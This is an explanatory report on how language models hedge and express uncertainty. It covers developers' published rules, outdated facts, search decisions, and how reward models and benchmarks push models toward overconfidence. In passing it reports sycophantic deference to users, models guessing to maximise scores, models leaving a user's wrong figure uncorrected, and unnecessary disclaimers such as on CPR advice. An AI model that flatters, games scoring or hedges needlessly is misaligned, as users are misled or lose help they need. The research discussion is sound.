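Courtesy gives a model another reason to hedge when it corrects a user. Psychologists use the term *conversational receptiveness* for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Its features include hedging, acknowledging the other person's view and pointing out areas of agreement. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that researchers often mistake receptiveness for sycophancy, in which a model gives up its own judgement to please the user.

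One study used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the top comment said they were. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote these comments to be more receptive and kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases. Yet common tests of social sycophancy, which look for signs such as validation and indirectness, scored the rewrites as much more sycophantic than the originals.

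Two hundred people then compared originals with rewrites. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher in quality, but the rewrites of models' own answers only 0.13 points higher. Rewriting increased receptiveness by similar amounts in both sets of text (2.70 and 2.20 standard deviations), so the difference in quality ratings probably arose because the Reddit comments were blunter than the models' answers, which were already polite.

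The experiment doesn't show whether hedging contributed to people's preference, because the rewrites changed several features at once. Participants also rated the quality of each reply, so their ratings don't show whether a softened "you were wrong" sounded less certain to them. A reader who takes "I think you may have been a bit unfair" as real doubt misses the verdict, even if the model kept it.

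A model can avoid the problem by stating the claim plainly while being polite to the person. In one of Isley and colleagues' examples, a user likes a poem that the model judges to be bad. The model can say that it understands the poem's appeal but that the poem has important flaws. Similarly, if a user has confused two drugs, saying "This might possibly be the wrong one" could get someone hurt. The model can instead say, "It's an easy mistake to make, because the two drugs have similar names, but this is the wrong one," which is polite without hedging.

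The order in which a model forms its judgement and considers tone also seems to matter. Isley and colleagues found that simply telling models to be more receptive could also make them more deferential. Having a model settle on its own judgement first made it more receptive without making it more deferential.

### Developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should handle uncertainty. Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, relies mostly on general principles, while OpenAI's Model Spec has more worked examples. The table compares the constitution with the October 2025 version of the Model Spec.

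| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When to qualify a claim | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has | Qualify when it would, or should, affect what the user does |
| Scientific authority | Follow the evidence, even against official scientific or government bodies | Emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support |
| Disputed questions | Represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking | Give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence |
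| Moral questions | Give honest assessments of hard dilemmas, but generally no unsolicited political opinions | Usually take no stance, but clearly condemn slavery and genocide |
| Evasive answers | Deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy is dishonest | No false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view |

Anthropic's rule on when to qualify a claim is that the model's words should match its own confidence, which should rest on evidence and sound reasoning. OpenAI's rule is based on the effect on the user. OpenAI tells the model to consider how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. These correspond to *p* and *L*, so its rule is close to the threshold rule.

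OpenAI ranks answers from confident and right down to confident and wrong, which implies that *c* and *L* are both positive. The ranking doesn't specify how large either one is, so two engineers could both follow it faithfully and choose thresholds of 1% and 90%.

A careful answer can satisfy both companies' rules when an error is unlikely but dangerous, though the rules can seem to conflict. If a model is 97% sure of a dose, OpenAI's rule favours a warning, while Anthropic's forbids sounding less than 97% sure. The model can give a reason to check without pretending to doubt the figure: "The usual dose is 5 mg. Check the label before you take it, because too much is dangerous." "I think it might be 5 mg" also warns the reader, but it does so by understating the model's confidence.

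OpenAI is more specific about wording. It wants the model to express doubt in conversational language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for numbers. The model should round uncertain quantities. If someone asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it may answer "over 100" or "100–150", but OpenAI counts "127" as a violation. When someone asks for an opinion, the model should present it as subjective ("in my view") rather than uncertain ("I'm not sure").

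This guidance is easier to override than the Model Spec's rules on honesty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, while cues in the conversation can override a guideline. The section on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, so a hurried, informal user might get fewer qualifiers without asking for that. The honesty rules limit this effect, because they also require the model to clarify uncertainty when needed.

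According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Cutting only the caveats might have made errors harder to spot. The notes also say that OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 to clarify what a model should do with false or unsupported premises, and to add a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits. The notes include no measurements of either change.

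Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published principles and had a model from the same company judge each one. Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. All the models are now old, and the Anthropic document was a 2023 predecessor of its current constitution, so the ranking is of little use today.

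Ahmed and colleagues discuss an earlier OpenAI rule on imminent harm, which told the model to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down, even though those instructions could save a life. Whoever wrote the rule presumably thought a disclaimer was harmless. But when someone's heart has stopped, the few seconds a rescuer spends reading one make *c* very large. The researchers blame the wording of the rule, and point out that developers increasingly use such rules to train models as well as to test them.

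### Who decides what is settled

Anthropic asks for several perspectives where consensus is lacking, and OpenAI wants a direct answer where there is no valid opposing view, but neither explains how a person or model should decide which questions those are. OpenAI's rule on proportion also combines two standards, acceptance and evidence, which can differ because a view may be widely accepted before there is good evidence for it.

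A model that deferred to official bodies would be predictable and easy to audit, but it would repeat their errors. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. The evidence was too thin to justify that, and the WHO later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. Official positions can also change for reasons other than new evidence. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its web page on vaccines and autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, even though large studies had found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

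A model could instead follow the majority of its training text, which is roughly what happens without any rule. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that this usually gives mainstream answers in technical fields because mainstream science dominates what is online about them, which the paper calls lucky. When models had less text to draw on, for a question about detecting a gravitational wave, the paper reports that most answers were bland descriptions of the detectors. Some included bizarre suggestions that ignored facts any specialist would know, such as that large detectors can't be turned. Following the majority also gives the wrong result if a campaign floods the web with one view.

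Anthropic lets the model weigh the evidence itself and disagree with official bodies when it has good reason to. That could have produced better answers in both the WHO and CDC cases, but it relies on the model's judgement, and a model can be confidently wrong about whether a consensus is sound. Askell and Carlsmith recognise part of the danger, noting that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to favour helping people weigh the evidence for themselves.

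OpenAI is more reluctant to let a model's values decide. It says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to follow by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for restraint on moral questions, but it is much less persuasive for factual ones, where if the model doesn't judge the evidence, its answer depends on whichever source it happens to treat as reliable.

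The most defensible policy is probably to treat an official position as strong evidence, but not as proof, and to be open about any departure from it. In March 2020, a model could have written that the WHO said COVID-19 wasn't airborne, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out, and that opening a window was an easy precaution. The threshold rule supports that answer, since the precaution takes little effort and an infection could do great harm. On vaccines, the model could report the CDC's new wording, state its disagreement on the MMR vaccine, and cite the studies. In each case the reader learns the official position, where the model's answer differs, and which evidence to check in case the model is wrong.

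## Qualifiers on claims that go out of date

A model can learn a fact correctly and still give a wrong answer later, because the fact has changed. The UK minimum wage for people aged 21 and over was £12.21 an hour from April 2025 and £12.71 from April 2026. If a model's training data ends in summer 2025 and it is asked for the rate twenty times in December 2026, it may answer £12.21 every time. Its estimated confidence is then 1, even though the answer is false. A worker who believed it could miss an underpayment of £20 on a 40-hour week.

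More samples won't help, and other signals from inside the model are of little use, since nothing in the training data shows that the wage went up. Studies of confidence often exclude this problem. Meyer and colleagues, for example, omitted claims whose truth changes over time from their test of factual accuracy. To catch outdated facts, a system has to account for how old its information is and how quickly that kind of fact changes.

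### The cutoff, the source and the question

How outdated an answer can be depends on the model's training cutoff, the date of the source it learned from, and the date of the question.

A model's training cutoff only limits how recent its sources can be. A model with a 2025 cutoff may give Paraguay's population from the 2022 census, so "as of 2025" would make the figure look three years newer than it is. Dating the figure by its source can cause the same error, since a 2025 news story may repeat the census count. In both cases the reader needs the year the figure applies to, 2022.

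A model can't learn the date of a question from its training data. Unless the operator puts today's date in the prompt, the model has to guess and may assume that little time has passed since its training cutoff. The date is useful even when the model has no newer information. If the prompt gives the date as December 2026, the model can infer that a wage set in April 2025 is past its next annual change, but it can't infer the new figure.

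### How quickly different facts change

| Kind of fact | Example | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The year the Berlin Wall fell | No qualifier |
| Slow | A country's population | A rounded figure and its date |
| Scheduled | A tax rate, or a president with a fixed term | The date it took effect and when it next changes; a search once that date has passed |
| Irregular | A minister, or a footballer's club | A search, or the date of the information if the model can't search |
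| Fast | A share price | A search; without one, no figure |

A country's exact population figure is out of date almost immediately, but the error grows slowly. If the population grows by 1% a year, a three-year-old figure is about 3% too low, which hardly matters in a talk. A fact that changes on a schedule goes out of date all at once. If a country normally revises its minimum wage each April, last year's rate is almost certainly right until the end of March, then almost certainly wrong.

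For irregular changes, a rough estimate of the chance that a fact has changed is

chance of change = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

Here *t* is the time since the information was correct and *m* is the average time between changes. If ministers hold a post for four years on average, and the model's information is 18 months old, the chance of a change is about 31%. This exceeds even the 20% threshold calculated earlier for low-stakes questions, so a warning is justified even if the model is sure of the name. The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any time, so it would underestimate the risk just after an election.

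### Giving a date instead of expressing doubt

A model can cover all of these cases with one standard phrase:

> As of my last update, the UK minimum wage for people aged 21 and over was £12.71 an hour.

The reader doesn't know when that update was, or whether the wage has had time to change since. If the model also uses the phrase for the fall of the Berlin Wall, it becomes a disclaimer and no longer helps the reader decide what to check. A specific version is barely longer:

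> The UK minimum wage for people aged 21 and over was £12.71 an hour from April 2026. The government sets a new rate every April.

Someone who reads this in December 2026 can use the figure straight away, while a reader in May 2027 can see that it is probably out of date and knows to look for the April 2027 rate.

Adding a date to a claim also removes a conflict between expressing the model's confidence and being accurate. In December 2026, "The minimum wage is £12.21" is false, but adding "I think" would understate the confidence of a model that always gives that figure. "The minimum wage was £12.21 from April 2025" will remain true, so the model can state it without a qualifier.

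This works only if the model knows when the fact was true. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models by pairing facts with correct and incorrect dates and comparing the probabilities the models assigned. The five best models distinguished correct from incorrect versions 72% to 83% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model tested, did best, and today's much stronger models may do better. Still, a model can recall the wrong date, which could make an old figure look current.

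The researchers suggest that training text mentions a fact most often around the years it begins or ends, such as the first and last years of a president's term. If so, models may be better at recalling when a fact began than at placing it in the years between. The starting date is often what a qualifier has to include.

### Recognising questions whose answers change

A system has to recognise that an answer may have changed before it can add a date or run a search. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) built a set of 4,757 questions for this purpose in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* Linguists labelled each question *evergreen* if its answer stays the same, or *mutable* if it can change. Most of the questions came from people using an AI chat assistant, and so many of those were mutable that the researchers generated 1,449 evergreen questions to balance the set.

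A small classifier was trained on 3,487 questions and tested on the other 1,270, in seven languages. It had an average F1 score of 0.906, a measure that combines how many questions of each kind it found with how often its labels were right. Among general models given ten examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B did best with 0.875, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. Random guessing would score 0.637. The classifier's lead may be smaller in practice, because all the generated questions were evergreen and it could have learned to recognise their style.

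The classifier mislabelled evergreen questions as mutable about twice as often as the reverse. For example, it labelled the area of Liechtenstein as likely to change, which would lead a model to add a date or run a search unnecessarily. Labelling "How many works has Stephen King written?" as evergreen is worse, because the reader would get an old count with no warning. Some questions can't be classified from their wording alone. An actor's list of films is nearly fixed once the actor has died, so classifying a question about it requires knowing whether the actor is alive.

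Two labels are also too few for choosing a qualifier. A population and a share price are both mutable, but a three-year-old population figure is still useful, unlike a share price of the same age.

Pletenev and colleagues found that mutable questions made up, on average, about 10% of six widely used question sets, and 18% of one of them, Natural Questions. The answers in these sets can be years old. One answer key from 2017 lists Dominic Grieve as Attorney General for England and Wales, although Richard Hermer held the post by 2025. A test based on that key would mark the current answer wrong, and a confidence probe trained on it would learn to treat the outdated answer as correct.

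### Whether confidence falls when facts change

Models are slightly less certain on mutable questions, whose answers change over time. Pletenev and colleagues gave 11 open-weight models 200 mutable and 200 immutable questions and measured uncertainty from the models' token probabilities. The correlation between uncertainty and mutability ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, depending on the model and the measure. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation, so a system that relied on uncertainty alone would miss many mutable questions. They report a weak trend towards higher correlations in larger models, but Llama 3.1 is a clear exception, with 0.33 for the 8B version and about 0.20 for the 70B version.

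Combining the classifier with confidence signals also helped little. On the six older question sets, adding its estimate changed the best AUROC for spotting Llama 3.1 8B's errors by between −0.02 and +0.03. The estimate alone was no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because about nine in ten of the questions have fixed answers, some of the answer keys are outdated, and the classifier estimates whether an answer can change rather than whether it has changed.

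These results don't show whether confidence drops for events close to the training cutoff, because the researchers didn't sort the questions by date. The wording of the question probably matters a lot. If you ask a model with a 2025 cutoff "Who won the 2026 men's World Cup?", it may decline or give varying answers, because it can't have learned the result. If you ask the same model "Who are the men's World Cup champions?", it may reply "Argentina", the 2022 winners, every time, because it learned that answer in training. Confidence about events in the last few months before a cutoff may fall somewhere in between, since people keep writing about an event for years and the training data contains only the earliest coverage.

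Researchers could test a model by asking about the same kind of event, such as the appointment of ministers, for each month before and after its cutoff. They should include both questions that name a date and questions that ask for the "current" minister, because a model that becomes less confident on the first kind may not do so on the second.

### Outdated answers about public services and elections

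Outdated facts do the most harm when people use them to claim money or exercise a right. In October 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a first report on this problem. The charity's team asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand on five criteria. One was timeliness, which included whether a chatbot recognised that its knowledge might be out of date.

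Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure. Some also gave different answers to the same question over time. Asking questions daily for ten weeks can reveal this inconsistency, whereas twenty samples taken within a minute could miss it because they might all draw on the same search results. However, 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong about public information in general.

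Full Fact also found that several chatbots stated rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For voter ID, one of the topics it tested, the place can matter as much as the date. Voters need photo ID at a polling station in a UK general election, but not in a Scottish Parliament election. "You may need photo ID" would be a poor fix, because it expresses doubt about a rule that is clear once the answer names the election.

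The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, gives an example that combines the two problems. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. That was true until December 2018, when Scotland replaced the grant with its own payment. The model may have learned a rule that was once correct for the whole UK, or applied a current rule in the wrong place.

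The example comes from a much larger test by the institute and its collaborators, described in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). They collected 2,781 pages from the government website gov.uk and had a language model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from them, in the style of posts on public forums. They then tested 11 models answering from memory, seven of them on 7,355 questions and four OpenAI models on 500 each.

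The models almost never declined to answer or said they were unsure. They did so in 0% to 1.37% of answers when the prompt contained no examples. A small classifier identified these answers, and it wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so only the highest rate, for Kimi-K2, was clearly above the classifier's error rate. The true rates could also be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted an answer only when the classifier labeled it with very high confidence. They deliberately treated answers with a disclaimer, or with advice to consult an expert, as ordinary answers.

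Majithia and colleagues scored each answer by how many of its claims the reference answer supported and how much of the reference answer it covered, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.2's median score was 0.96 but its mean was only 0.81, so most of its answers were very good and some were very bad. It declined to answer or expressed uncertainty in just 0.2% of cases, so users had little help telling the good answers from the bad ones.

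The scores don't separate outdated answers from other errors. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the claims were correct. The reference answers will also go out of date as gov.uk changes. Majithia and colleagues expect this to start almost immediately and plan regular updates.

Election deadlines are scheduled in advance, and errors about them have especially high stakes. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT about one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

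Claude once gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Voters who relied on them could have missed the real deadline and been unable to vote, whereas dates that were too early would only have inconvenienced them. For a question like this, a chatbot should look up the deadline and name the election office that published it, even if the model always gives the same date from memory.

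Users can also supply outdated or mistaken figures. In a test for Which?'s *Can you trust AI?*, ChatGPT did not correct a question that put the annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, at £25,000, when it was £20,000. The answer needed to give the correct allowance and the tax year it applied to. Hedging the investment advice would not have corrected the mistake.

### When to search and what to believe

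Yona and colleagues argue that a model's confidence still matters when it can search for facts it never learned. They want the model's own uncertainty to guide when it searches and how much weight it gives the results. Otherwise it will waste time looking up facts it could have supplied correctly without searching, or fail to look up facts it couldn't. They add that a good search engine may supply the right answer even when the model's uncertainty gave no sign that it needed one, so tests of the final answer can hide poor judgement that shows up when a search fails.

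Their argument works well for obscure facts, where a model's answers tend to vary, but less well for outdated ones. A model that always gives the minimum wage as £12.21 has no internal uncertainty to prompt a search. Yona and colleagues contrast a model that detects its own uncertainty with software that decides when to search based on the type of question. For facts that change, the type of question is often the better trigger, so a system should search when either the model is unsure or the answer is likely to have changed.

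At least one chatbot, GPT-4o, seems to have worked partly this way. Pletenev and colleagues gave it their 400 questions and recorded when it searched the web. Its searches correlated more strongly with whether the answer could change (at least 0.66) than with measures of uncertainty (at most 0.36). Those measures came from other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty may have played a larger part than these correlations suggest.

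A search usually takes a few seconds, less time than a reader would need to check the answer. A search is therefore justified at a lower chance of error than a warning is. A sensible system might search for a minister's name after only a few months but still answer from memory when asked what year the Berlin Wall fell.

When a page contradicts the model's memory, the kind of fact matters again. Take the minister whose name the model learned 18 months ago, with a 31% chance that someone else now holds the post. Suppose the model finds a recent page that names a different person, and 5% of such pages are wrong. The chance that the page is right is then

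(0.31 × 0.95) / (0.31 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90

If an equally reliable page gives a different year for the fall of the Berlin Wall, and the model has only a 1% chance of being wrong about the year, the same calculation gives the page a 16% chance of being right. Even if the model is equally consistent in both answers, it should accept the page's correction in the first case and reject it in the second.

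This complicates a proposal by Yona and colleagues to test AI agents by penalising them for "trusting sources that conflict with known knowledge". The penalty makes sense when a source contradicts what the model knows about the Berlin Wall, but it would also penalise the model for accepting a correction about the minister, unless the test counts something as known only when it is unlikely to have changed.

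### Outdated search results

A search run today can still return an old page. In December 2024, BBC journalists tested four chatbots on 100 questions about the news (The Decoder, *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*). Microsoft's Copilot relied on out-of-date articles for an answer about Scottish independence, according to DIGIT. Those chatbots are now old, but the problem continued in a larger follow-up. Journalists from several public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them, including invented and outdated information (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*). That figure doesn't measure how many errors came from old pages.

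A chatbot's choice of sources can add to the delay. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on news from six BBC regional services, five of which publish in languages other than English. English Wikipedia was still the most cited source overall, and nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English. An English page about Paraguay may repeat a figure that the country's statistics office has since revised, so a chatbot should look for the original source when the exact number matters.

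A chatbot that mentions only its search can make an old figure look new. Suppose that in December 2026 it finds nothing more recent than a page from May 2025. It might write:

> I searched the web, and the UK minimum wage for people aged 21 and over is £12.21 an hour.

The reader will reasonably assume that the figure is current. The answer should instead give the date of the page and explain why that date matters:

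> The newest page I found is from May 2025 and gives £12.21 an hour for people aged 21 and over. The government sets a new rate every April, so I'd check gov.uk for the one that started in April 2026.

If the page has no date, the chatbot should mention that too, since the reader would otherwise have no reason to suspect the figure is old. An undated page about the fall of the Berlin Wall doesn't need this warning, because facts about a past event don't go out of date the way a current figure does.

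## Why training produces missing and unnecessary hedges

A language model picks up its hedging habits over several stages of training. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into a chatbot, first by training it on example answers and later by rewarding its good answers. Researchers have tested some of the likely causes of bad hedging, but others are only inferences.

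| Proposed cause | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text seldom voices doubt | Missing hedges | Inferred, with some evidence against it |
| Fixed "I don't know" labels | Missing and unnecessary hedges | Inferred |
| Raters and reward models mark down hedges | Missing hedges | Experimental for reward models, correlational for raters |
| Rewards depend only on the right answer | Overconfidence | Experimental, in small models |
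| Benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know" | Guessing | Proved for the scoring rule, inferred for its effect on training |
| Safety training, liability and imitation tie cautions to topics | Unnecessary hedges | Inferred |

### Pretraining text

Yona and colleagues argue that base models seldom express doubt because they learn from authoritative text such as encyclopedia entries and textbooks. The people who write these mostly know their subject or have looked it up. A writer who can't find a painter's birth year usually leaves it out instead of writing that they couldn't find it.

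Pretraining may make hedges rare, but the preference for strengtheners seems to come later. When Zhou and colleagues prompted older GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to show how certain they were, the base models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the versions trained on human feedback did the reverse.

A base model's uncertainty shows in its token probabilities. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. A model that gave 90% to continuations that appeared only 70% of the time could therefore improve its score by lowering that probability.

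Good calibration doesn't prevent errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, develops an argument that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It uses the example of birthdays, which no pattern can predict. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much is missing from the data. The model may spread its probability over many dates and still write one without a hedge.

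### Fixed "I don't know" labels

Developers next train the model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Some examples pair a hard question with "I don't know" to teach the model to express doubt. Yona and colleagues point out that these answers stay the same while the model's knowledge changes.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 questions that one model got wrong and gives each the target answer "I don't know". A newer model might know 300 of the answers, and training on these examples would teach it to say it doesn't know facts that it does know. If the examples instead give unhedged answers to questions the model can't answer, it learns to sound sure when it is guessing.

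Yona and colleagues argue for this but do not test it experimentally. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, avoided fixed labels by basing each hedge on how well the model's own answers agreed with one another. This made the wording more faithful than prompting did, but they did not compare it with fixed labels, so the result doesn't show how much harm fixed labels do.

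### Raters and reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If raters dislike hedges, the chatbot learns to leave them out.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such a bias in four public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters weren't drawn to emphatic wording. In direct comparisons, they chose plain wording over both. The differences are small, and the datasets don't contain the same answer with and without a hedge, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

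A reward model can turn a slight preference in its training data into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues took a reward model trained on these datasets and had it score questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with strengtheners 0.82, and those with hedges −1.86. Accuracy can't explain the gap, since the openings contained no answers, though a reward model may score such fragments oddly.

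In a cleaner test, Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer. Reward models consistently preferred the version with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Chatbots trained on preferences also gave themselves mostly high scores, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale.

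The researchers then retrained the reward model to favour high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. Chatbots trained with it were better calibrated than those trained with the original, which is strong evidence that the original reward model caused part of the overconfidence.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and the top model in a current ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right and wrong answers. OpenAI's ranking of answers places a hedged error above a confident one, but all five reward models scored the confident error higher. Hedging the right answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

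Replacing human raters with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with hedges.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Post-training can change a model's intrinsic confidence as well as its wording. Suppose a base model faces many questions on which its first choice is right 65% of the time and its second choice 35%. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it will be right on about 55% of the questions (0.65² + 0.35²). If it always gives its first choice, it will be right on 65%. Training that rewards right answers therefore favours giving the first choice every time. If asked one of these questions twenty times, the model would then give the same answer each time, even though its first choice is wrong on 35% of the questions.

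OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence of a model losing calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Tian and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's token probabilities also became less calibrated after RLHF.

More recent models show the same pattern. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. The base models produced between 38 and 104 of these, and the post-trained versions between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

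The direction of this result is more certain than its size. For Qwen3-8B after post-training, the paper reports 1,768 such errors in one place and 924 in another, apparently under the same conditions. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models themselves, but their figures suggest that the chat format also plays a large role. Removing the markers that set up a conversation eliminated between 47% and 83% of the confident errors in the three models they tested, though those models still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions.

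Many of the new errors are hard to detect by asking the same question again, because the post-trained models repeated the same false name or date in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 after post-training. That drop may not apply to all answers, since Farquhar and colleagues also tested chat models and found an average AUROC of 0.79.

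Fine-tuning on example answers damages calibration in some cases but not others. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that calibration got worse when models were trained on general instructions and tested on academic questions in many languages. Setting the target probability for each token in the examples slightly below 100% reduced the damage, so training towards complete certainty is probably part of the cause. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the kinds of tasks in the test gave a calibration error of 3.4 points and an AUROC of 0.88, while reinforcement learning on the same data gave an AUROC of 0.81. Fine-tuning may have done much better in this study than in the first because the training and test questions were similar.

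### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers choose data and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, so a benchmark's scoring rule can shape a model that never trains on that benchmark. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher average score than declining to answer whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

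A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The average score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% sure then gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 75% sure breaks even. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average, so it should decline.

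Few benchmarks have such a penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

The paper also shows how accuracy can favour a model that makes more errors. Two OpenAI models answered 4,326 short factual questions:

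| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini despite making almost four times as many errors, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer many questions. When the prompt told both models that declining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and scored slightly higher, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. Most of its earlier refusals were sensible, since answering those questions added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones.

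Guessing provably maximises the usual score, but we can only infer how far this has influenced developers' choices. OpenAI's article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but argues that they encourage guessing.

The argument also explains guessing better than missing hedges. If a grader checks only the date, "I think it was 1874" earns the same point as "1874", so a model gains nothing by dropping "I think". The bias in reward models and automated judges is a more likely reason for missing hedges.

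### Reasoning training

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, and often reward them only when the final answer passes an automatic check. This reward has the same flaw as a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model became overconfident when trained for correctness alone, but was well calibrated when the reward used the Brier score. Other small models showed similar trends. Better calibration may still come with worse discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard training of this kind improved the Brier score and calibration error but lowered AUROC.

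In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correctness. During training, the model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by counting calibration error only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on correct solutions. The proof used to explain this behavior requires a single correct solution, which is slightly too strong, since spreading the probability over several would earn just as much. If those solutions all end in the same answer, the model's repeated answers will still agree completely. This consistency becomes a problem when the model carries it over to new questions and gets them wrong.

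Reasoning can nevertheless help models express their confidence better. Yona and colleagues cite studies that found this, and others in which reasoning increased hallucinations or made models less willing to abstain. These findings can all be true. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions, get 20 of them wrong and claim 80% confidence every time. After reasoning training, it might answer 95 and get 45 wrong, but claim 85% confidence on most right answers and 50% on most wrong ones. It would then make more than twice as many errors, but its percentages would be far more useful for finding them.

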